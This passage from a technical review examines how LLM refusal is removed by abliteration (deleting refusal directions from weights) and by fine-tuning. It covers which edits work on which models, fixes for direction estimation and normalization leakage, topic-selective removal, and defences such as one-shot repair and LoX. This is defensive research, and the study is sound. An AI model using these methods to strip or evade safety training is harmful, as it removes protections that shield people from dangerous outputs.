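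Llama-2 7B is the best evidence in the table that the number of directions matters. Neither single direction had much effect, but attack success rose steadily from 7.5% with two deletions to 45.9% with four and 59.1% with seven. The count is still hard to interpret, because many of the candidate directions were similar. Deleting seven reduced the distance between the harmful and harmless averages from 8.82 to 2.18, and the spread of the harmful activations around their own average from 5.85 to 1.25. Relative to that spread, harmful prompts were about as far from harmless ones as before. Much of what the edit deleted was therefore variation among harmful prompts, which may have little to do with refusing.

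### The cost to other abilities

An attacker can keep deleting directions for as long as the model stays useful. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four abliteration tools and found that mathematical reasoning suffered most. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the change ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8. The standard errors were 1.2 to 1.4 points, so the gain could be measurement error, but the loss could not. Large losses are avoidable, since two tools that calculate their edit in a single pass lowered scores by less than 0.3 points on average across three models.

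Scores on knowledge tests change less. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, deleted refusal directions from 24 models. One model's MMLU score dropped by 2.8 points, and no other model's score changed by more than 0.6 points.

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, averaged scores on five tests of knowledge, math, instruction following and programming. Across 42 edited models, the average changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Abliteration tools commonly try to limit damage by measuring how far an edit shifts the model's predictions for the first token of harmless replies, but this shift had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the change in average score. The shift over whole replies correlated more strongly (−0.48). An attacker who watches only the first token could miss real damage, although most of these edits did little damage.

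### Newer models against older ones

The developer of a newer abliteration method had reported that deleting refusal directions increasingly fails on recent models, and Young designed a 2026 study mainly to test this claim. One possible reason is that newer safety training spreads refusal over more directions. Young edited an older and a newer model from each of four families, all with 22 to 32 billion weights, plus a pair of smaller Qwen models. Young then used WildGuard, an automatic judge, to count how many of 972 harmful prompts each edited model still refused. The prompts came from test sets separate from the dataset used to choose the edits, although 44 exactly or closely matched prompts in that dataset.

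Most of the edits deleted one direction or four, and had ranks of one to six. (The rank can exceed the number of directions because some of the edits also restore each row of the matrix to its original length, to limit side effects.) The newer method doesn't estimate a refusal direction. For each matrix it fits a correction of rank 50,

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has 50 columns and $A$ has 50 rows. The fit moves the matrix's outputs for harmful prompts toward its outputs for harmless ones, while keeping the harmless outputs where they were. Every search had the same number of trials and the same limit on first-token changes.

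The table shows how many percentage points more the newer model refused than the older one:

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After low-rank edits (average) | After the rank-50 edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
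| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Newer models are not consistently harder to edit. In the larger Qwen pair and the small pair, most of the difference in refusal after low-rank edits existed before editing. The newer Mistral model initially refused more than the older one, but editing eliminated that difference. Only the OLMo pair fits the developer's claim well. Its two models refused about equally often at first, and the newer one resisted the low-rank edits, while the rank-50 edit worked on both.

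Results also depended on the test prompts. On the 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled, low-rank edits left 49.3 points more refusal in the newer Gemma model than in the older one. On the other 772 prompts, which came from public benchmarks, the edits left 6.8 points less refusal in the newer model.

#### How much of this is chance

The search for a good edit starts from random settings, so a different random seed can produce a different edit. Young repeated all ten searches for the small Qwen pair with a second seed, and the share of refused prompts changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. For the rank-50 edit, the newer and older small models differed by 14.2 points with the first seed and by zero with the second.

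From these repeats, Young estimated a standard deviation of 9.2 points for a single search. The difference between two independent searches then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 9.2 \approx 13$ points, which puts a threshold of two standard deviations at about 26 points. Only five of the 16 comparisons in the four main pairs, with one edit in each, exceeded this threshold. Averaging three low-rank edits lowers it to about 15 points, well below the OLMo difference of 36.9.

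This assumes that results vary between searches as much for large models as for small ones, and by the same amount at every refusal rate. If results vary more when a model refuses about half of the prompts, as many percentages do, the OLMo increase after low-rank edits is the only one of these differences between older and newer models that clearly exceeds chance.

#### Why the comparison does not isolate dimension

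If newer models used more refusal directions, deleting four should work better than deleting one. The share of harmful prompts that each newer model still refused gives little sign of that:

| Newer model | Unedited | One direction | One direction, row lengths restored | Four directions, row lengths restored | Rank 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% | 38.0% | 40.4% |
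| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 40.4% | 67.8% | 0.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 41.7% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% | 7.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% | 54.6% | 18.0% | 21.9% | 18.9% |

The columns with restored row lengths are the fairest comparison, because both edits also remove from each direction the part it shares with ordinary harmless activations. Four directions beat one only in Olmo-3.1, by 23 points, which is less than the 26-point threshold for a single comparison. In Qwen3.8, deleting one direction left less refusal than either the four-direction or the rank-50 edit. Removing refusal from that model can't require many deletions if one is nearly enough. The four-direction search may have been at a disadvantage because it has an extra setting to tune within the same number of trials.

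The rank-50 results for Gemma-4 and Olmo-3.1 don't show that refusal uses many directions either. A rank-50 correction can do anything a rank-1 correction can, so it may have succeeded by using one better direction, or a different one for each matrix. The methods also differ in what they optimize and how they search. The models in each pair differ in size, architecture and training as well as age, and Young did not measure the dimension of refusal in any of them. Labunets links greater stable rank to weaker ablation in a smaller OLMo model, so dimension is a plausible but unproven explanation for Olmo-3.1.

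A model that resists these searches can still be vulnerable to abliteration. Young also tested edited models that other people had published. One version of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7% of the harmful prompts, compared with 10.8% after Young's best edit. A version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%, compared with 14.0%. The average test scores of both of these versions stayed within one point of the original model's.

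### Refusals by subject in 24 models

Hadetskyi and colleagues, who work for a security company, wanted a model that would help with authorized hacking tests but refuse other harmful requests. If refusal uses several directions, deleting one might remove refusals on one subject and leave the rest.

They came closest with Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model. They computed the difference in means from cybersecurity prompts alone, using offensive requests as the harmful set and educational or defensive ones as the harmless set. After the edit, refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7% on the company's own test. The model still refused all requests for explicit content, 88% of those for misinformation and 75% of those about violence, but only 44% of those that violated privacy. The effect was weaker on prompts from public benchmarks. Refusals of cybercrime requests fell from 88% to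 51% and of misinformation requests from 98% to 74%, while refusals in the other four categories fell by 6 to 14 percentage points.

In five other models, the researchers computed a refusal direction for each subject. The cybersecurity direction had cosine similarities of 0.56 to 0.70 with the others, while the directions for violence and illegal goods had a similarity of 0.94. If a prompt shifts the activation along its own subject's direction, deleting another direction whose cosine similarity with it is $c$ leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the shift's length. Deleting the cybersecurity direction would therefore leave 71 to 83% of the shift for other subjects, but deleting the violence direction would leave only 34% of the shift for illegal goods. How selective an edit can be depends on these angles, and a model could have many refusal directions that are too close together to delete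 separately.

Selective results were rare among the 24 models, which ranged from 0.6 billion to a trillion weights. Although cybercrime was the target, refusals of cybercrime requests fell by an average of 15.5 points, while refusals of misinformation requests fell by 22.3.

Size did not predict which models lost their refusals. The largest reduction at the strongest setting was 22.8 points for Kimi K2, zero for the 123-billion-weight Mistral-Large, 38.9 for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 for Qwen3-14B. Hadetskyi and colleagues identify the safety training method as the best predictor. Models trained with direct preference optimization typically lost about 30 points. They report losses of 5 to 8 points for models trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several replies to the same prompt against one another. Mixture-of-experts models, in which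 each layer has many alternative MLPs and uses only a few for each token, were also more resistant on average.

The evidence that the training method matters is weak. All the GRPO models belong to the Qwen3 family, so the method's effect can't be separated from the effects of everything else those models share. Qwen3-8B, also listed as a GRPO model, lost 38.9 points, which is far outside the stated range.

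The Mistral results also suggest that resistance doesn't depend on the model alone. Hadetskyi and colleagues classify Mistral-Small as fully resistant, with a change of less than one point, but Young reduced refusals in a similar version from 73.6% to 4.0%, also by deleting one direction. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can remove refusal from the models that resisted their edit, though these tools remove it for all subjects at once.

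### Other explanations for resistance

A model can keep refusing after an edit for reasons unrelated to the number of refusal directions it normally uses.

#### Later layers compensate

Young cites earlier studies in which later layers compensated for a component that researchers had disabled. The implications for dimension depend on how much of the model the edit covers. Hadetskyi and colleagues edited at most 30% of the layers, so the remaining layers could write the deleted direction back into the residual stream. A model might therefore resist such an edit even if its refusal used only one direction.

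If the edit covers every matrix that writes to the stream, compensation has to use a different direction. Such compensation is a backup in the sense of the OR gate, and it does add a dimension to refusal. But the backup may become active only after the deletion, and measuring the intact model would then miss it. Young did not measure compensation in the five pairs.

#### Normalization lets part of the direction through

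The weight edit is equivalent to directional ablation only if each part's output enters the residual stream unchanged. In Gemma 2, Gemma 4 and both OLMo models, the output first passes through a normalization step. This step divides the output $u$ by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by its own learned gain, $\gamma_i$. The component that reaches the stream along $r$ is

$$\frac{(\gamma \odot r)^{\mathsf T}u}{\operatorname{rms}(u)}$$

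where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The edit ensures that $r^{\mathsf T}u = 0$, but this expression is then sure to be zero only if all the gains are equal.

In the toy example, suppose the gains are 2 and 1. Before the edit, the output (5, 5) has a root-mean-square size of 5, so normalization turns it into (1, 1) and the gains turn that into (2, 1), which has a component of 2 along $r$. After the edit, the output is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $r$. But normalization and the gains turn it into about (2.26, −0.85), which has a component of 0.68 along $r$, about a third of what it was before the edit.

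To test how much this matters, Young corrected the one-direction edit for the gains. Refusal fell further in all four models, by 4.2 points in Gemma-2-27B, 19.9 in Gemma-4-31B, 3.1 in OLMo-2-32B and 7.5 in Olmo-3.1-32B. Leakage therefore explains some of Gemma-4-31B's apparent resistance, but little of Olmo-3.1-32B's. After the correction, Olmo-3.1-32B's refusal rate was still 57 points higher than OLMo-2-32B's, down from 61. The corrected edit also lowered Gemma-4-31B's average test score by 21 points, and its score on a programming test by 53, so general damage may explain part of its lower refusal.

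#### The estimated direction is wrong

Deleting one direction can also fail because the estimated direction is wrong. The activations of nearly all prompts may share a large component, and the difference in means can include part of it. Let $s$ be the true refusal direction and $m$ the shared direction, at right angles to each other. Suppose the average activation is $8s + 4m$ for harmful prompts and $10m$ for harmless ones. The difference is $8s - 6m$, so the estimated direction is $r = 0.8s - 0.6m$.

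| | Before | After deleting $r$ | After deleting $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful average | $8s + 4m$ | $4.8s + 6.4m$ | $4m$ |
| Harmless average | $10m$ | $4.8s + 6.4m$ | $10m$ |

Deleting $r$ leaves more than half of the refusal signal in harmful prompts and adds the same amount to harmless ones. Deleting $s$ removes the whole signal from harmful prompts without changing the average for harmless ones. Refusal is one-dimensional in this example, but the standard method makes it look resistant to deletion.

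Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, found this problem in real models. They deleted a direction from the activation after the last layer, where its effect on the next token can be calculated exactly. When they deleted the ordinary difference in means, Llama-3.2-3B still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal. They then removed the direction's component along the average harmless activation. This raised attack success from 10% to 57%, although the edit still deleted only one direction. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the ordinary direction made half of the replies collapse into repetition, and using the corrected one reduced this to 1%.

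The choice of harmless prompts can matter as much. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) compared two sets of harmless prompts in a small experiment with a 2-billion-weight Qwen 3.5 model and ten test prompts. Editing any one of six layers eliminated all ten refusals when the harmless prompts were general, but at least nine refusals remained in every test when the harmless prompts covered the same subjects as the harmful ones.

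According to Petrov, matching the subjects made the difference between the averages too small for the edit to have an effect. But $R$ in the standard formula contains unit vectors, so the length of the difference doesn't matter. A more likely reason is that sampling error distorts a small difference more than a large one. Winninger also used harmless prompts that matched the harmful ones in subject and structure, which might have contributed to the poor results for the difference in means in the larger Qwen3 models. However, Hadetskyi and colleagues relied on matching to edit Kimi K2 successfully.

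A failed estimate of the direction may also explain the one edit in Young's study that had no effect. Deleting the ordinary difference in means left Gemma-4-31B refusing 90.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 89.3% before. The rank-50 edit, which uses no estimated direction, reduced the refusal rate to 0.6%.

#### The judge miscounts refusals

Measured resistance also depends on what counts as a refusal. Hadetskyi and colleagues searched replies for 31 patterns such as "I cannot". Young compared a similar phrase list with WildGuard's verdicts on the same replies. When both covered the full reply, the phrase list gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher for edited models, mainly because safety warnings often appeared late in replies that WildGuard classified as compliant. A model that complies but adds a warning can therefore look resistant. Agreement between the two methods, on a scale where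 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for the original models and 0.39 for the edited ones. Agreement between WildGuard and another language-model judge was much higher, at 0.82, but no human checked which of them was right.

A reply that doesn't refuse may still be harmless. In the four main pairs, HarmBench's classifier labeled only 75.1% of the replies without a refusal as harmful. An edited model's attack success rate will therefore tend to be lower when it is based on harmful content than when it is based on missing refusals.

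Broken text causes larger errors. Dang and Ngo found that two standard safety judges give opposite scores to repetitive, collapsed replies, which can create an apparent effect of 46 points. This is a particular risk when comparing the deletion of one direction with the deletion of several, because each further deletion may damage the text as well as reduce refusal. If the judge counts garbled replies as harmful, deleting extra directions will seem more effective at removing refusal than it is.

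## Fine-tuning attacks: sensitive directions in the weights

Abliteration changes weights to remove chosen directions from the activations. Fine-tuning changes them in whatever way lowers the error on the training examples, so the damage to refusal depends on which directions in weight space refusal is sensitive to. There can be thousands of those directions even if refusal uses only one direction in the activations. Training can also leave the refusal direction in place and weaken refusal another way, such as by strengthening a competing signal to answer.

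### Freezing the weights that refusal needs

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, made an early attempt to find these weights in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2's chat model. Their main score for a weight $w$ estimates how much the loss $L$ would change if the weight became zero:

$$I(w) = \left|\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|$$

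They averaged this score separately over refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary instructions, then kept the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. To find directions, they similarly took the singular value decomposition of each matrix's outputs on the two sets of replies, and kept the refusal directions orthogonal to those that ordinary answers depend on.

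Both sets were small, at about 3% of the weights and 2.5% of the ranks. Removing such a set raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, with only a mild loss of accuracy on six standard tests. (A reply counted as a success if it lacked stock refusal phrases, so some successes may have been harmless replies.) Still, 2.5% of a matrix of rank 4,096 is about 100 directions, far more than the one that Arditi and colleagues deleted from the activations.

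A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could freeze the few weights critical to refusal, but Wei and colleagues found that freezing them protected the model only against minor changes. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights.

The score finds the weights that refusal uses now, but misses the ones that could override it later. As a toy example, suppose a model refuses whenever weight $a$ is greater than weight $c$, and safety training has left $a = 5$ and $c = 0$. The score for $c$ is zero, because $c$ is already 0 and setting it to zero changes nothing. A defender who relies on the score will freeze $a$ and leave $c$ free, and training can then raise $c$ to 6, so that the model no longer refuses.

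### How harmless training reaches sensitive weights

In the quadratic damage model, a random change to billions of weights hardly affects a behavior that is sensitive to only a few directions. Fine-tuning on harmless data should therefore be safe, yet it often weakens refusal. Springer and colleagues explain this with three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

1. Nearly all of the behavior's sensitivity lies in $d$ directions in weight space, and each of these has an eigenvalue of at least $\lambda$.
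2. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradient $g$ of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in those directions.
3. As the weights change, the gradient turns toward those directions. This is *curvature coupling*.

If training takes very small steps, the weights $\theta$ move continuously against the gradient. After a time $t$, which is proportional to the number of steps, they have moved by

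$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. By the second condition, the first term is nearly harmless. By the third, $Hg$ has a component in the sensitive directions, so the weights drift into them in proportion to $t^2$. Damage grows with the square of the drift, and therefore with $t^4$.

Suppose a model has one harmless weight $a$ and one sensitive weight $s$, both starting at zero. The damage to refusal is $4s^2$ (an eigenvalue of 8), and the fine-tuning loss is $-a + as$. At first, only raising $a$ reduces the loss, so training doesn't change $s$. Once $a$ is positive, lowering $s$ also reduces the loss. Early in training $a \approx t$ and $s \approx -t^2/2$, so the damage is about $t^4$, which is 0.0001 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.0016 at $t = 0.2$. Because doubling the training time multiplies the damage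 by 16, refusal could seem unaffected for a while and then fail quickly.

The second condition matters because even a component of 0.1 along $s$ in the first gradient would by itself cause damage of $0.04t^2$, which is more than $t^4$ until $t = 0.2$. The fourth-power law can therefore describe the damage only once the effect of any initial overlap is relatively small.

#### What the theory assumes

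The main proof assumes that the model's answers have exactly the ideal probabilities before fine-tuning. An appendix replaces this with the weaker assumption that the quadratic formula, minus a cubic error, gives a lower limit on the damage near the starting weights. The theory also needs smooth losses and small steps. The damage is inevitable only if the third condition, curvature coupling, holds. Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable, but they did not measure curvature coupling because it takes too much computation.

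The proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap. Its lower bound is a term that grows with $t^4$ minus an error that may grow with $t^3$. For small $t$, the error can exceed the $t^4$ term, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The toy example avoids this problem because its damage is exactly quadratic. Curvature coupling is a plausible way for harmless training to do harm, but the fourth-power law remains unproven.

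The theory also doesn't show that a low dimension makes refusal fragile, since it allows $d$ to be any number. Spreading the same total sensitivity over more directions would help only if harmless training tended to drift along the most sensitive direction.

#### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues tested the first condition in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. The sensitivity matrix $F$ in their theory is the *Fisher information matrix*, which they estimated by averaging $g g^{\mathsf T}$ over the gradients $g$ from 100 safe replies. A few eigenvalues dominated in every part of the network. Some concentration was unavoidable because an average of 100 such products has rank at most 100.

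They then fine-tuned both models on several datasets, either by training all the weights or with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a low-rank adapter for each matrix. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the replies to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark, from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, all weights | Qwen3, LoRA | Llama-3.2, all weights | Llama-3.2, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
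| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 math problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Harmful requests with answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred math problems made Qwen3 much more harmful but had little effect on Llama-3.2. With LoRA, neither the math problems nor the summaries made Llama-3.2 more harmful, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

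For each fine-tuned model, the researchers also calculated an overlap score, $\Delta^{\mathsf T} F \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the weights. This is twice the damage that the quadratic model predicts. When they trained all the weights, the score was clearly higher for the bad advice and the harmful answers than for the harmless datasets. However, it did not detect the harmful effect of one set of 100 ordinary instructions, which earlier researchers had selected for that effect. When they used LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness. The score also increases with the size of the weight change, so some datasets may have scored high because they changed the weights more, not because they changed them in more sensitive directions.

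### Damage in the last layers

Refusal might be fragile because its sensitivity is unusually concentrated, but testing this requires a comparison with another ability. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares refusing with answering science questions. In the starting model, the largest eigenvalues accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science answers. The reciprocals of these shares give intrinsic dimensions of roughly 2.0 and 3.7.

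They gave Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B extra training on 256 or about 10,000 refusals, which brought the attack success rate to zero on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. Then they fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions from Alpaca. The MMLU scores are for training all the weights on 100 examples:

| Model and extra refusals | Attack success, all weights, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples | MMLU before | MMLU after |
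|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, 256 | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 10,000 | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% | 63.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 256 | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 10,000 | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% | 73.7 | 68.7 |

Guo and colleagues emphasize that refusal declined much more than other abilities. That is true of Qwen, but Llama lost about 14 to 16 points on MMLU, so part of its loss of refusal may be general damage. LoRA did far less harm with 100 examples, though its advantage shrank with 5,000. It is not a dependable safeguard. In Springer and colleagues' experiment, it did about as much harm to Qwen3 as training all the weights.

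Choosing the data carefully reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 harmless examples whose gradients were least similar to those from harmful training. Fine-tuning Llama on them still raised the attack success rate to 53–55%, compared with 63–83% for random examples. This is consistent with training drifting into sensitive directions later on, but the gradients may also have overlapped with those directions from the start.

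#### Flat or sharp

The two studies seem to disagree about curvature. Springer and colleagues describe alignment as a region of sharp curvature, where small steps in the wrong direction do great damage. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made the region flatter, reducing the largest eigenvalues by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After harmless fine-tuning, sharpness rose again in the last layers. In the final layer's MLP output matrix, it grew by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and 1.2 for science answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes this part of the network fragile.

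The measurement is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the loss of refusals causes the rise in sharpness rather than the reverse. The measurement uses the gradients for a fixed set of refusals from the same data as the extra safety training. These gradients are small when the model assigns the refusals a high probability, and they grow when that probability falls.

#### Has the refusal signal gone?

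Guo and colleagues think of safety training as routing the model's existing representation of harm to a refusal. To see whether fine-tuning had erased the refusal signal, they converted the activation at each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those of compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. Likewise, in the toy example with weights $a$ and $c$, refusal is intact but something else outweighs it.

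They also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the position where the reply begins. Copying the activation after the last layer restored 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance scores. This is weak evidence about where the damage is, because only a normalization step and the conversion to token scores come after the last layer. Copying that layer's output would therefore transfer almost any difference between the models, wherever it arose.

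The weaker effect of copying earlier activations is more informative, because it means the later layers of the fine-tuned model could still turn a safe activation toward compliance. But those layers also read the prompt tokens' activations, which still came from the fine-tuned model. The last layers are a likely place for the damage, but the experiment does not rule out earlier ones.

### Does safety have directions of its own?

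A defense that protects a few sensitive directions will work well only if useful training rarely needs to change the weights along them. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on math problems and, separately, on harmful answers. Then they kept only the part of each weight change that lay along the leading directions of the earlier alignment training.

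The share of the change that lay along those directions was about the same for harmful training as for math training, and random directions captured just as much. If the directions were specific to safety, harmful training should have used them more. The leading directions tended to affect behavior more than random ones did, raising math scores in one case and harmfulness in the other, but the advantage for harmfulness was small. In one comparison, Llama-3.2 1B scored 3.66 out of 5 for harmfulness with the leading directions and 3.55 or 3.56 with two kinds of random ones. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 1.90 with the leading directions and 1.92 or 1.83 with the random ones. The researchers conclude that these directions strongly affect behavior in general and are not specific to safety.

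They also compared the weight changes from safety training, harmful training and useful training. If safety had its own subspace, the changes from safety training and harmful training should overlap the most, because harmful training removes what safety training adds. That pair never overlapped the most and sometimes overlapped the least. The activations for harmful and helpful prompts also occupied overlapping subspaces. This is compatible with a refusal direction, because two groups of activations can vary along the same main directions and still have different averages.

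Wei and colleagues isolated weights that mattered for refusal and little else. They selected weights by their effect on refusals and excluded those that ordinary answers need, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues selected directions by how much training had changed the weights. A small region specific to safety could exist outside the directions in which the weights changed most.

#### Why a protected subspace may not be enough

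One kind of defense filters each weight change, deleting the part that lies in the protected subspace. When Ponkshe and colleagues tried such a filter, math ability fell along with harmfulness. To see why, suppose that the subspace contains a quarter of both the harmful change and the useful change, measured by squared length. The filter then removes a quarter of each. With a wider subspace that contains three-quarters of each, it would remove three-quarters of each, so adjusting the width can't block the harmful change without also removing useful learning.

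Springer and colleagues add that the sensitive directions can rotate as the weights change, so a filter computed at the start can go out of date. Without rotation, curvature coupling would not defeat a filter applied at every step. In the toy example with weights $a$ and $s$, a filter that held $s$ at zero would prevent all the damage. But a filter can fail if other weights become sensitive, which may be what happened when Wei and colleagues froze the originally sensitive ones. Filtering also requires the defender to control the training, so it doesn't work against someone who has downloaded the weights.

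### Restoring refusal with one example

If removing refusal takes a change in only a few weight directions, restoring it might not take many either. Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to zero with 10 safety examples after harmless fine-tuning on 100. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, needed only one example, even after deliberately harmful training. They took 100 harmful questions with answers, fine-tuned each model on them, and then trained it repeatedly on a single refusal. These are the attack success rates on HEx-PHI:

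| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After training on the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

Repairing GPT-4.1 took 10 examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many. Repair worked equally well after training on 1,000 harmful examples. A Llama-3.1 model fine-tuned on both math and harmful answers had a math score of 84.7% after repair.

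Zhang and colleagues used a search to pick the example from 256 candidates. The most effective were general refusals, such as declining to explain how to get around security checks. In Llama-2 7B, three general refusals each reduced the attack success rate to 0.3% or less, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%.

#### Why one example is enough

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the low rank of the safety gradient, which is the gradient for a refusal. In the four open models they analyzed, the 20 largest singular values held 86% to 95% of its squared magnitude. However, a short example can't produce a gradient of high rank. The gradient for a matrix is a sum with one term for each token, which multiplies the error signal $\delta$ at the layer's output by the layer's input $v$:

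$$G = \delta_1 v_1^{\mathsf T} + \delta_2 v_2^{\mathsf T} + \dots + \delta_T v_T^{\mathsf T}$$

Its rank is therefore at most $T$, the number of tokens, which is only a few dozen for a short question and refusal. The researchers give no figures for equally short examples on other subjects, so the low rank may be unrelated to safety.

Two other results are more persuasive. The gradient directions from a single refusal overlapped strongly with those from the whole set of refusals, at 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would explain why one example can stand in for many. The researchers also restored refusal to its original level without further training, by changing each matrix along only the 20 leading directions of the safety gradient. When the change was too large, the models began to refuse harmless requests.

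They also prove an upper limit on the number of training steps needed for recovery. The limit is proportional to the intrinsic dimension of the curvature of the loss and does not depend on the number of weights. The proof assumes that training cannot stall before reaching the lowest possible loss. The same mathematics applies to an attacker who trains a model to comply. If spreading refusal raised the intrinsic dimension of the attacker's loss, the limit would rise, but an attack could still finish in far fewer steps than the limit allows.

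Refusal is easy to recover, which suggests that fine-tuning suppressed it rather than erased it. Guo and colleagues found further evidence without changing any weights. When they made one fine-tuned Llama model begin its replies with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", the attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could apply a one-example repair after every job, but the repair offers no protection once an attacker has the weights, since the attacker has no reason to apply it.

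### Strength without added dimension

A developer who plans to release a model's weights has to protect refusal beforehand. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, do so by exaggerating what safety training has already done. If $\Delta W$ is the change that safety training made to a matrix $W$, and $P_k$ projects onto the $k$ leading directions of that change, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + \Delta W + \alpha P_k\,\Delta W$$

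This requires no further training. The main experiment used $k = 6$, the smallest number of directions that reproduced the aligned model's safety on their own, and $\alpha = 1.25$. The method therefore makes the change along those six directions 2.25 times as large.

The model was Llama-2 7B, which the researchers had aligned themselves by direct preference optimization on 65,600 examples. GPT-4o mini judged the replies to 100 AdvBench requests after fine-tuning, and only those with the worst possible score counted as successful attacks:

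| Fine-tuning data | Attack success without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% |
| Everyday instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| Everyday instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| Examples that tell the model to be absolutely obedient | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Harmful requests with answers | 63% | 9% |

LoX adds no new directions to the weight change, and it makes the change more concentrated as measured by stable rank. For example, if the six leading singular values are all 1 and the squares of the rest add up to 24, the stable rank is 30. Multiplying those six values by 2.25 reduces it to about 11. Refusal became more robust in this experiment even though the safety update's dimension, as measured by stable rank, went down.

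The earlier threshold model of refusal may explain this. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is at least 5. If the signal starts at 10, fine-tuning that subtracts 6 leaves 4, and the model stops refusing. If the signal starts at 22.5, the same fine-tuning leaves 16.5, and the model still refuses. Perin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they plotted attack success across a plane in weight space. The ordinary aligned model lay in a narrow safe valley, and LoX moved it to a wide, flat region farther from the unsafe boundary.

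#### How reliable the protection is

The results vary widely. The 42.3% for the obedience examples is an average of three runs, at 12%, 38% and 77%. In a Llama-2 model aligned on only 22,500 examples, LoX raised attack success from 69.3% to 81.3% after the same fine-tuning. In a Mistral model fine-tuned on Alpaca, LoX lowered attack success only from 69% to 66%.

More intensive fine-tuning also weakened the protection. When the researchers trained longer on Dolly and chose the most helpful version of each model, attacks succeeded 60% of the time without LoX and 33% of the time with it.

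LoX also lowered the main model's helpfulness before any attack, from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale of 1 to 5, and some of its refusals shrank to a bare "No". A less capable model might look safer because it writes fewer useful answers of any kind. That is probably not the only reason the LoX model looks safer, because after the original Dolly fine-tuning it was slightly more helpful than the model without LoX, at 2.23 against 2.07.

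#### Strengthening more directions

Perin and colleagues also varied how many directions they strengthened in the main model. These are the average attack success rates after fine-tuning on the obedience examples:

| Directions strengthened | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 6 | 97.6% | 46.7% |
| 100 | 77.0% | 7.3% |
| 500 | 69.3% | 58.0% |
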